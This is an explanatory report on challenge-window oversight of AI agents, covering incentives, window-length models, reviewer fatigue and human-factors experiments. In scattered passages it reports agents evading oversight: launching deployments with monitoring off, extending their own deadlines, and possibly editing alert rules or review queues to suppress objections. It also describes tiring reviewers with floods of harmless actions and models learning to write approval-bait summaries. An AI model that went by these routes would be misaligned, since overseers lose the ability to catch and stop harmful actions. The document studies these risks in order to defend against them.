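Yin and colleagues recommend planting errors and paying for each one caught, as airports test screeners with false images of weapons. If 1% of items contain a planted error, the stake per error falls to about $500. The average cost per check is still $5, plus the cost of creating the planted errors, but the reviewer now has an error to find about once a day. The payment also no longer depends on the agent's reliability.

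The company can create a planted error by altering a correct output or by reusing a mistake that somebody has already corrected. Reused mistakes look more natural, but their supply is limited. Yin and colleagues were considering data labelling, where a missed planted error does little harm. A planted server deletion is more dangerous because it goes ahead if nobody objects. With held execution, the company can drop planted actions when the window closes. Under execute-first, it would have to run the deletion on a copy of the server.

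Attention tests are harder to transfer. A rollup's computation has one right answer, which is hard to guess and easy for a program to verify. To test whether an engineer has thought about a deletion, the company would need a question it can already answer, such as which service last used the server. The engineer could also pass the question to an AI model. *opML* (2024) applies the checking game to the outputs of machine-learning models, but rerunning a model can't show whether acting on its output would be harmful.

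### False objections and collusion

A reward large enough to make people check also tempts them to object without checking. With a $50,000 bounty and one harmful action in 10,000, an objection made without checking (a blind objection) earns $5 on average and costs nothing, so it pays to object to everything. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) therefore combines large prizes for finding errors with fines for false reports. In this example, a fine of just over $5 would be enough if the arbiter never made a mistake. If the arbiter wrongly upheld 1% of bad objections, a blind objection would earn about $505 and the fine would have to be about $510. With planted errors and $500 bounties, a fine of about $10 would be enough.

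The project behind curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, ran a bug bounty until AI-written reports of imaginary bugs overwhelmed it. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, describes how curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, tried to stop them. He made reporters declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. People he banned could return the next day with a new account. Public shaming worked a little. The project ended the bounty in January 2026, and its developers blamed the reward itself, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. A deposit would have made false reports cost money, which none of Stenberg's measures did, but it might also have put off honest newcomers.

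Collusion is a danger whenever the reward for a challenge comes out of the proposer's bond. A proposer whose false claim is about to fail can have an accomplice file the winning challenge and collect the reward. Mamageishvili and Felten note that rollups destroy part of the bond for this reason. In *Hollow Victory* (2025), Lee calculates that a proposer with an accomplice loses only the part of the bond that the winning challenger doesn't receive, and adds that Arbitrum guarantees the challenger just 1% of it. Such a small reward makes collusion expensive but weakens the motive to check. In Mamageishvili and Felten's example, paying the checker 1% of the bond instead of all of it would make false claims ten times as common.

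Inside a company, a $50,000 bounty would give an engineer a reason to set an agent up to fail and tip off a colleague. Planted errors lower the prize, but anyone who knows where they are can tell others.

### What an employee or an AI model can lose

Few employees could pay a $500 penalty for missing an error, let alone $50,000. They can lose a bonus, a promotion or the job, but only if the employer can tell whether they are checking. A reviewer who handles 100 actions a day sees a real error two or three times a year, too rarely for anyone to judge their work. If errors were planted in 1% of actions, the same reviewer would see about 250 planted errors a year. Within a month or two, a manager could tell a reviewer who catches 80% of them from one who catches 40%, and the risk of losing salary would then give reviewers a reason to check.

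*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that research on people's reliance on AI has focused on individuals' thinking and information, and has often overlooked workplace metrics and rewards. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models one such reward. In the model, workers can give a task to an AI and then decide how carefully to verify the output. When the employer rewards visible verification, a wider range of workers verify and careless delegation does less harm. The reward matters most for workers who are moderately good at checking but have little reason of their own to do it. These results come from chosen parameter values. In practice, rewarding visible checking could also lead reviewers to keep a log open without reading it, so it is probably better to base pay on how many planted errors they catch.

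A check by an AI model may cost five cents instead of $5. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, checking is then worthwhile for whoever runs the model if they have $500 at stake per real error, even without planted errors. The model itself has no money or job to lose, so its developers have to supply the incentive in training. Rewarding accuracy alone would fail there too, because a model that approves everything would be right 99.99% of the time. Adding planted errors to the training data removes that shortcut, but the model may learn to recognise the planted errors instead of the harm. A contract could also give the company that sells the model an incentive by making it pay for each planted error the model misses, as long as the customer keeps the planted errors secret.

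## Models of how long the window must be

A reviewer who has good reason to check an action can still run out of time. The challenge window has to cover the time to notice the action, judge it, object, and stop or reverse it, so a company that counts only the time to judge will set its windows too short.

### The four delays

Nuclear safety analysts make the same calculation for plant operators in an emergency. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) method, the timeline starts with an event such as a reactor shutdown. Analysts estimate the last moment at which a response would still help. The time available runs from when operators have received and acknowledged a warning until that moment. The time required is the time to detect the problem, understand it and decide what to do, plus the time to carry out the decision, including walking to the equipment and putting on protective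 clothing.

Operators can fail by running out of time, with probability P<sub>t</sub>, or by making a mistake despite having enough time, with probability P<sub>c</sub>. The overall chance of failure is

1 − (1 − P<sub>c</sub>)(1 − P<sub>t</sub>).

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) proposes a similar timeline for AI agents. It adds the time from the agent's action to an AI monitor's flag, from the flag to a human review, and from the review to a remedy. In its example, an incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and the run ended 2.5 hours after that. Nearly 90% of the time passed after the review began. With a one-hour window, the review would have begun with 42 minutes left, but the run would have ended after the window closed.

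Stopping an agent can be unreliable as well as slow. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on its models, warns that the monitor works separately from the agent, so an action may finish before the monitor flags it. Stopping the conversation doesn't undo earlier actions. An alert that lists a request as paused means only that the system has registered a block, so the developer must check whether the agent has stopped. The fourth delay therefore ends when somebody confirms the stop.

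In held execution, all four delays must fit inside the window, because a late cancellation has no effect. In execute-first, only the objection has to meet the deadline, but the damage can continue until the reversal is complete.

### The detection-time curve

Suppose challengers look at 80% of harmful actions and object to every one they look at. Half of their objections arrive within 10 minutes, and half of the remaining ones arrive in each further 10 minutes. A window of W minutes then catches this share of harmful actions:

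a(W) = 0.8 × (1 − 2<sup>−W/10</sup>)

| Window | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 40% |
| 20 minutes | 60% |
| 30 minutes | 70% |
| 1 hour | 79% |
| 4 hours | 80% |

Doubling the window from 30 minutes to an hour adds nine percentage points, and the next three hours add about one. No window catches more than 80%, because nobody looks at the other 20%. Raising coverage to 90% would let a 30-minute window catch 79%, the same as a one-hour window at the current coverage. In the NRC's terms, P<sub>c</sub> is 20% here and a 30-minute window makes P<sub>t</sub> 12.5%, so the chance of failure is 30%.

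The curve flattens this early only if slow objections are rare. If the median stays at 10 minutes but one objection in ten takes more than an hour, a 30-minute window catches about 63%, a one-hour window 72%, and a four-hour window about 79%. These figures assume objection times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow cases. A company that knows only its median can't tell which of the two curves applies.

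Meanwhile, the cost of waiting keeps growing. Take an agent that wants to install a security patch under held execution. One patch in 1,000 is faulty and would do $100,000 of damage, so the average loss without review is $100. Every minute without the patch also adds ten cents in expected losses from attacks. The total expected loss in dollars is

100 × (1 − a(W)) + 0.10W.

A 58-minute window gives the lowest loss, about $27. A four-hour window is less safe, with a loss of $44, because reviewers catch hardly any more faulty patches while the server stays exposed for three more hours. If attackers were already using the flaw and each minute cost $1, the best window would be about 25 minutes.

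Under execute-first, late objections recover less of the loss because other work builds on the mistake. If the recoverable share of the loss starts at 100% and halves every 30 minutes, a 30-minute window recovers 56% of the potential loss and an hour recovers almost 60%. No window can recover more than 60%, but cutting the median objection time from 10 minutes to 5 would raise that limit to 69%. A very late reversal can destroy enough good work to do more harm than the mistake did.

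### Reviewer capacity

The curve assumes a reviewer is free to look. If the company's screen flags the 720 boundary-crossing actions each day and each takes two minutes to check, the work takes 24 reviewer-hours a day, or three people on eight-hour shifts with no breaks. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) writes the condition as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs to review, L is the time each one needs and C is the reviewer time available. A longer window can help reviewers catch up after a busy hour, but it can't make up for a permanent shortage of reviewer time.

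With only one reviewer, the order of review matters as much as the length of the window. Suppose the 720 actions arrive evenly over an eight-hour day, 90 an hour, and the reviewer checks 30 an hour in order of arrival. With a four-hour window, the reviewer takes six hours to reach the action that arrived at the two-hour mark, and its window is just closing. Every action the reviewer opens in the last two hours has already gone ahead. The reviewer could make those hours useful by skipping expired actions and taking the riskiest first, but would still see only 240 of the 720.

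Delays also grow sharply before a team reaches its limit. Suppose one reviewer's checks average two minutes, and both arrivals and checking times vary at random. The standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 18 minutes before a check starts if the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, 38 minutes at 95%, and more than three hours at 99%. A small rise in the agents' output can therefore make a previously adequate window too short.

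Reviewers under this pressure tend to check less. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), time spent on one AI output delays the tasks waiting behind it, so a reviewer with a long queue needs stronger grounds for suspicion before checking. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence that when promotions cut the hours patent examiners had for each application, the examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

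Monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, according to Pistillo and colleagues. After automated filtering, people review about 50 of them. At that rate, if an incident produced 5,000 flags that needed a human decision, reviewing them would take almost two years. Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company could work faster in an emergency, but even at two minutes a flag, it would need 42 people to finish within a four-hour window.

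### Reviewer fatigue

A tired reviewer may also miss harmful actions among those they review. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) argues that asking people to review more actions can therefore make a system less safe. Turan combines measurements of an AI guard with a simulation of a human reviewer.

Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. They included 54 ambiguous cases, such as installing a package, and 23 disguised or adversarial ones, such as an encoded command to delete files. Turan labelled 42 actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. A guard that combined fixed rules with a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. The guard sent any action that scored at or above a threshold to the human reviewer, a step called escalation.

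Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, to test how far reviewers would agree on the labels. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. These figures were measured, but on one model playing all three parts, so they are weak evidence about people. If people disagree as much, many objections will need an arbiter, whose decision also takes time.

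Turan simulated the fatigue. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a set capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%. Turan then varied the guard's threshold and calculated how many dangerous actions got through.

| Reviews before fatigue | Safest share to escalate | Danger missed at that share | Danger missed if everything is escalated |
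|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety peaks below full escalation in all three cases. Turan says this follows from the assumed fatigue curve and isn't a finding about real people.

The finding that full escalation is not safest must also depend on the order of review. Even the most tired reviewer in the simulation catches 20% of dangerous actions, so an extra review can do harm only by pushing a dangerous action further back in the queue. If the reviewer took the actions with the highest risk scores first, extra low-risk actions would land at the end, and full escalation would be safest. A challenge window allows this sorting because many actions are open to objection at once.

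The simulation also covers an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones to tire the reviewer. If the reviewer has a capacity of 25 reviews and the guard escalates 88% of routine actions, an attack with 50 harmless actions has a 40% chance of success. If the guard escalates only 26%, the attack always fails until there are about 100 harmless actions. Sorting by risk would defeat this attack too, but only if the guard gave the malicious action a high score.

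### Chained actions

Most of an agent's steps depend on earlier ones. A 20-step task with a 30-minute hold on each step includes ten hours of waiting, even if nobody objects. Without the holds, an agent that takes one step a minute will have taken ten more steps by the time a typical objection arrives, and any of them may rely on the challenged step.

A compromise is to let the agent finish all 20 steps on a copy of the files and hold the result once for review. If each step takes two minutes to check, reviewing the batch takes 40 minutes, so a 30-minute window is too short. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a rule that requires an agent to review its own results at the end of a response if it has made at least 10 tool calls or worked for 5 minutes, excluding idle time and time spent waiting for the user. A company could use the same trigger to start a review by someone else.

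Reviewing each action in its own window can also miss harm that is spread over several steps. Turan gives the example of an agent that reads a secret, writes it to a public file and then pushes the file to a shared repository. If the steps are more than 30 minutes apart, a 30-minute window on the first will have closed before a reviewer can see from the last what the secret was for. OpenAI similarly says that when models work unattended for hours, days or weeks, monitoring single actions is no longer enough to track the intent of the whole run. The company could keep every step open to objection until the window on the last one closes, but the first step of a week-long run would then stay provisional for more than a week.

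### Blocked objections

A challenger may notice a false claim in time and still lose because someone keeps the objection from being recorded. Berger, Felten and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*, calculate how long a rollup's window must be when an attacker pays to keep objections out. In a rollup dispute, the honest side must get a series of moves recorded on the main chain, Ethereum, before time runs out. A builder chooses which transactions go into each new block, and the attacker can bribe the builder to leave out the honest side's move.

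In the basic model, the window contains T blocks and the defender needs to record N moves, at most one per block. For each block, the defender offers a fee and the attacker sees the offer. If the attacker offers at least as much, the move stays out and the attacker pays. Otherwise the move goes in and the defender pays. The attacker wins by keeping the defender out of T − N + 1 blocks, since that leaves fewer than N. If the attacker has a budget of A and the defender a budget of D, the first theorem in the paper states that the attacker can force a win exactly when

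A ≥ D × (T − N + 1) / N.

The proof gives each side a simple strategy:

- The defender offers D/N for every block, which it can afford to pay N times. To win, the attacker must match that offer in T − N + 1 blocks, at a total cost of D(T − N + 1)/N. An attacker with less money than that loses.
- The attacker matches every offer up to D/N and lets higher ones through. The defender can't record N moves this way, because each would cost more than D/N and the total would exceed D. The attacker therefore blocks the T − N + 1 blocks it needs, and an attacker whose budget meets the condition can afford them all.

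Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so a one-week window contains about 50,000 blocks. Rollups chose that length with a different kind of censorship in mind. A dispute on the rollup Arbitrum can take 60 moves, and an attacker who won could steal about $10 billion. If the attacker is willing to spend that much, the budget ratio is 49,941/60, or about 832, so the defender needs about $12 million.

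The defender has an advantage because it pays for only 60 blocks, while the attacker pays for nearly every block in the window. Shortening the window quickly reduces that advantage. By the same formula, the defender would need about $84 million with a one-day window and about $2.5 billion with a one-hour window. Reducing the number of moves in a dispute helps far more than lengthening the window. If a dispute took one move instead of 60, $12 million would give the same protection with a window of less than three hours.

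Berger and colleagues also consider the roughly 2% of block builders who are harder to bribe because they use default software that ranks transactions by fee. To keep a move out of one of their blocks, an attacker has to fill the rest of the block, which costs about 60 times the defender's fee. Allowing for these builders cuts the defender's requirement to $5.6 million. If about 20 builders could each add the move to a block, the requirement would fall below $1 million. The model leaves out Ethereum's base fee, which rises when blocks are full, and attackers who open several disputes at once.

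Inside a company, an agent may be able to block an objection at no cost. If it can edit the alert rules, filter the on-call engineer's email or mark items in the review queue as resolved, it doesn't have to outbid anyone, and no window is long enough. This is a practical concern, since Pistillo and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's agents launched deployments with monitoring switched off. The proposer must therefore have no control over the channel that carries objections. A second, independent channel helps, as having 20 block builders does, because the attacker has to stop every one of them from carrying the objection.

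The proposer must not control the clock either. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports five runs in which AI agents did research under a time limit. In three of them, after the software had condensed the agent's conversation, the agent mistook an old message for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. One agent noticed and withdrew the extra time. The mistakes did no harm because the researchers took all their timings from separate management records. An agent that kept the clock for a challenge window could cut the reviewers' time short through a similar mistake, or on purpose.

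### Setting a window from measured times

A company can set a window for each kind of action from its own measurements.

1. Find the last moment at which an objection still helps. For a deleted server, that may be when the backup expires or when customers first lose access. Under execute-first, this moment limits the useful length of the window. Under held execution, the company chooses the length itself and pays for it in delay.

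2. Plant errors and record all four delays for each one, at night and on busy days as well as in quiet hours. Count the errors that nobody catches, and run the test with a much longer window than the one planned. A log of real objections made under a 30-minute deadline contains none that took longer, so it will always make 30 minutes look sufficient.

3. Use the whole spread of times. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024), a conference paper on nuclear plants, warns that a single figure such as the mean can hide the risk from differences among crews. If the day team needs 20 minutes and the night team 60, the average is 40 and a 45-minute window looks long enough, yet the night team will miss every deadline. Small tests are also imprecise. With 100 planted errors, a measured catch of 70% could be off by about nine points either way.

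4. Lengthen the window until another minute would cost more in delay than it prevents in harm. If too many planted errors still get through at that length, the company needs wider coverage, faster reviewers or prior approval, because more time won't help.

5. Compare the reviewers' workload with their capacity, and keep checking after launch. Among the failures that Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, examine is oversight that becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene. A growing queue is an early sign of it, and the company can respond by slowing or pausing the agents or bringing in more people.

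6. Start the clock when the notice reaches a challenger, and keep the time on a system that the agent can't change. The clock should pause when no reviewer is on duty or the alert channel is down. In held execution a pause only delays the action. In execute-first it preserves the right to object while the damage continues, so the agent's dependent work should pause too.

7. Let a challenger who has found something suspicious stop the clock while they investigate. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a stronger rule for its most serious alerts. If the teams on call can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity, so doubt now stops the agent instead of letting it continue. Any extension needs a time limit and a named person who decides when it runs out. Otherwise one challenger could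 hold up the work indefinitely by asking for more time.

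## Experiments on people who can veto

In the models so far, reviewers' catch rates and response times were inputs. Researchers have studied both, often with pilots and drone operators, under two arrangements. The first, management by consent, is the same as prior approval. In the second, management by exception, the machine acts unless the operator vetoes the action. If the operator has a set time to veto, this is held execution.

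### Pilots who had to give consent

Requiring a person's consent doesn't ensure that they understand the proposal. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descent scenarios while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each scenario contained a different conflict, in which either the instruction combined incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the conflict came from how the automation carried out the instruction, and were most likely to miss those conflicts when the automation did more than they expected.

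*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes how some flight computers also delete the altitude limits for the descent when a pilot enters a new landing runway. Pilots often don't notice, because they check for the changes they expect. A reviewer of coding agents can make the same mistake by confirming that a command does what the user asked and overlooking what else it does.

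Olson also describes a 1999 simulator study of a system that loaded air traffic instructions automatically. Pilots who used it knew less about the aircraft's current state. They were less likely to notice when an instruction to "descend" gave an altitude above their own. When the aircraft climbed, some wasted time looking for a fault in the autopilot. Execute-first review could cause similar delays, because the reviewer has to work out what the agent was doing before reversing it.

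Olson and Sarter tested only consent, so their results can't show whether a veto would have worked better. A pilot who doesn't notice the conflict will let the proposal through under either rule. But consent requires the pilot to respond to each proposal, while under a veto a proposal can take effect even if the pilot never looks at it.

Pilots prefer management by consent, mainly because it keeps them in control. But the 206 airline pilots surveyed in *Automation management strategies* leaned towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical. Their leaning towards exception when time is short is worrying, because time pressure made Olson and Sarter's pilots miss more conflicts.

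### Drone operators with a veto

Most of the direct comparisons between consent and exception use simulated drones. In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper had people supervise one, two or four of them. Consent led to better performance than manual control or exception, according to *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005). It also gave operators the best awareness of the situation, although they didn't always find the work easier.

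A later experiment by Ruff and other colleagues found no difference between the two modes, probably because people didn't use the veto as intended. When the machine announced an action, they usually carried it out themselves before the time ran out, so exception became something like consent. The researchers then varied the time allowed for a veto, with four drones throughout. The two modes again did equally well, but shorter limits increased the operators' workload and worsened their performance. A short window may therefore make review worse as well as shut out late objections. An operator with four drones can act before the machine does, but nobody could do this for 10,000 actions a day.

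Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, ran an experiment that comes closer to held execution. Twelve people, a mix of students and military personnel, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. For three of them, automation armed and fired the weapons, but they had up to 30 seconds to veto each action. The other nine armed and fired the weapons themselves, with different amounts of planning help. Everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected events and one with 13. In each session, messages cancelled some of the targets, and the operator had to make sure no drone fired on them.

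Operators destroyed seven cancelled targets in the busier session and one in the quieter one. If each operator had the planned number of chances to make this mistake (three in the busier session and two in the quieter one), the error rates were about 19% and 4%.

Cummings and Mitchell suspect that the veto group suffered from automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without looking for evidence against it. The veto group destroyed more cancelled targets than two of the other groups, but so did the group with the least help, which fired every weapon by hand. The differences between the groups were far from statistically significant (p = 0.878), and each group had only three people. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan nevertheless wrote in the summary of their 2005 report that management by exception led to more wrong strikes. The experiment provides good evidence that a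 heavy workload causes errors, but almost none about whether a veto does.

The veto group had the highest overall scores in the busier session, though its lead was significant over only one other group. Its members also had a better grasp of what was happening. But they were as slow to answer messages as the people who did everything by hand, which suggests they had little attention to spare. Not having to fire the weapons saved them work, but they still had to follow what all four drones were doing.

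In all the groups, most of the time that drones spent waiting for attention came from operators not noticing that they needed it. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan put this share at 63% in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. Cummings and Mitchell estimate in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008) that such lapses reduce the number of drones one person can handle by 36%, even under management by exception. The time to notice may well be the longest of the four delays that a challenge window has to cover.

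One overloaded operator concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to watch all four drones, missed six targets and left one drone circling for nearly five minutes. These are only two people, but their results fit the earlier advice that a reviewer whose queue is too long should check the riskiest actions and skip the rest.

### Deciding when to object

Someone who notices a problem may still hesitate to intervene. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied a proposed system in which pilots would choose their own routes and air traffic controllers would step in only for exceptions. They gathered four controllers, a flight dispatcher and a pilot around a mock radar display and gave them an incident to resolve. Two streams of traffic were about to cross when one aircraft lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude.

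The controllers first considered taking control of all the incoming aircraft, but this would have overloaded them and perhaps delayed traffic unnecessarily. Taking control of only the nearest aircraft might have made things worse, since nobody knew what the aircraft behind them would do. A general warning would have been little use because the controllers didn't know where the silent aircraft was heading. In the end, one controller asked whether they had to do anything at all.

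They had no strict time limit, so the difficulty came from the decision itself. Dekker and Woods conclude that intervening early is hard to justify because the evidence is thin, while intervening late leaves too little time to solve the problem. Experience may not help much, because if a controller steps in early and nothing goes wrong, nobody learns whether stepping in was necessary.

Six people discussing an imagined system can't show how often real controllers would hesitate. The dilemma is also milder for held execution, because an agent's deletion, unlike an aircraft in flight, can usually wait while an engineer investigates. Execute-first is closer to air traffic control, because the situation keeps changing while the reviewer gathers evidence. An alarm that calls the reviewer at a fixed level of risk doesn't solve the problem, because it tends to go off too early or too late. Dekker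 and Woods would prefer the machine to report continuously how much difficulty it is having. A coding agent could do this by flagging that it has tried three ways around a permission error, before it tries a fourth that deletes something.

### Vigilance and rare targets

People get worse at watching as time passes. In a 1948 experiment, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second.

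Mackworth's signals disappeared quickly, whereas an action in a review queue stays visible until the reviewer moves on or the review window closes. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes this distinction for X-rays, which also stay on the screen. People still miss things in such images, particularly things they rarely see.

The best-known demonstration is a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, which varied the share of bags containing a target in an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Later experiments have repeatedly found the same effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer. Radiologists and airport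 screeners show the effect too, despite their training.

There are several explanations, and more than one may be right:

- People stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes many misses to searches that end before the person has looked at the target.
- They become less willing to report a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how both correct reports and false alarms fall when targets are rare.
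- Their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of searches and concluded that this was the main cause.
- They get into the habit of pressing the "nothing there" button and respond before they have finished looking.

If habit is the cause, a challenge window might help a little, because a reviewer who passes an action too quickly can still object until the window closes. It wouldn't help a reviewer who never looked at the dangerous part of the command.

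Wolfe and other colleagues later tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only one improved the detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. It added short bursts in which targets were common and people were told whether they were right. Money may also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal, although rarity affected performance more than reward did.

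Planting errors in 1% of an agent's actions can make checking worthwhile for reviewers, but people in the 2005 experiment missed four times as many targets when targets were that rare. A company might do better with occasional bursts of planted errors followed by prompt feedback. The catch rate during those bursts would probably overstate how many errors reviewers catch after they end.

The effect may differ in size for code review, because a reviewer has to work out what a command will do, while a searcher looks for a gun in a picture for a few seconds. Still, if 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, harmful actions are ten times rarer than the rarest target in the 2005 experiment.

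### Planted weapons at airports

Many airports already plant errors by having their X-ray machines sometimes add a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag, a method called threat image projection. The screener then learns whether they caught it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* lists three purposes: to make threats more common, to give screeners feedback they almost never get from real threats, and to measure their performance.

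The case that planted images improve detection is largely indirect. Feedback motivates people, and motivated people tend to do better on mental tasks, so screeners who get feedback may find more real weapons. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how many more they find. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted cases did not improve sensitivity, the share of cancers found, over having the images screened twice. Planted cases might still be better than a single ordinary screening, but the result suggests that a company with money for only one measure should consider a second reviewer first.

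Using planted images to measure performance is better justified, provided the images resemble real threats. If screeners can recognise a projected gun by some flaw in the image, their scores will be too high. The same would happen with people reviewing an AI agent's actions if every planted server deletion involved a server with an odd name.

### Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a much larger experiment on people who had to approve an AI agent's actions. The experiment compared two ways of checking commands from Claude Code, the company's coding agent: asking the user for permission, and auto mode, in which an AI classifier allows or blocks each action.

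Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study, in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

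The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's figures for where the two disagreed make it possible to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If either the testers or auto mode could have stopped a command, together they would have blocked 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that auto mode caught, but only 6 of the 116 (5%) that it missed. The testers would have caught about 16 of those if their errors had been independent of auto mode's. This looks like the correlated error that the cost model leaves out.

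Testers also blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates compare different people. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation for the drop, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's timing was random. If it wasn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

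Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The announcement doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode blocked safe commands in the trial. The 89% is less informative without that figure, because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

The setting was artificial too. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it was damaged, so engineers protecting their own servers would probably be more careful. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and real mistakes are often harder to spot. So 13.6% could be too low or too high for a real company, but the artificial setting is unlikely to explain the whole gap between that figure and reliable review.

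The trial also tested prior approval. Each prompt interrupted the work until the tester answered, and approving was the quickest way to resume. Accept-unless-challenged review would interrupt reviewers less, so they might be slower to form a habit of approving. But some of the 143 testers who blocked the dangerous command might never have looked at it.

### Whether agents push people out of oversight

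The decline in Anthropic's trial is an example of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that fatigue is part of a larger problem, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer".

Their argument begins with the user, who wants the agent to finish a task but also has to supervise it. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so the user falls back on shortcuts, such as trusting the agent to follow its plan. As the agent takes over more of the work, the user gets less practice and becomes less able to recognise mistakes. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared for a machine's rare failures as the machine improves.

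Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi add that approvals from tired reviewers can make the agent worse. If developers treat approval as a sign of success and train on it, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve without scrutiny. Accept-unless-challenged review would increase this risk if developers counted silence as approval, because the training data would then include actions nobody had read.

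The paper reports no new experiment. Its evidence for lost skills comes partly from users' own accounts and from studies of other activities, such as writing essays with a language model. Anthropic's trial supports the claim about fatigue within a session, but can't show whether people lose skills over months. One objection is that users will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts, and the person has to follow its plan as it unfolds. Despite this difference, people may well learn which of an agent's actions deserve attention.

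There are arguments for and against having reviewers act only on exceptions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend saving people's attention for decisions that require human judgement and showing them a finished batch of work at once, and a challenge window allows both. But they also warn that people who rarely need to intervene lose track of what the system is doing. The drone experiments give some support to each side, since the veto group understood current events better than the people working by hand but had no more attention to spare.

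Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest that reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the work without AI. They also suggest that the reviewer should not be someone who benefits from approval, which would rule out the user waiting for the agent to finish. Reviewers who miss planted errors could be given a break or retraining. This differs from the incentive models, in which the same records would set pay. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well.

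None of these experiments compares consent with exception for the same AI agent's actions, but a modest change to Anthropic's trial could. One group of testers would answer prompts as before, while another would see the same commands in a list, each due to run after ten minutes unless the tester objected. With about 310 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the block rate from 13.6% to 6.8%. A trial of 1,053 people would be large enough for a third group who only reviewed someone else's agent. Adding this group would show how much of the poor result comes from testers wanting to get on with their own work.

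## Tests of AI models as reviewers

An AI model can check an action in seconds, and in Anthropic's trial the reviewing model's block rate didn't fall during long sessions. A company could have a model check all 10,000 actions its agents take each day, so human attention would no longer limit review. Safety would then depend on which harmful actions the model catches and how many harmless ones it flags.

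Most published tests cover prior approval, where the agent cannot continue until the reviewer answers. The catch rates should also apply to a model that objects within a challenge window, because it makes the same judgement. However, if that model crashed, actions would go through unchecked.

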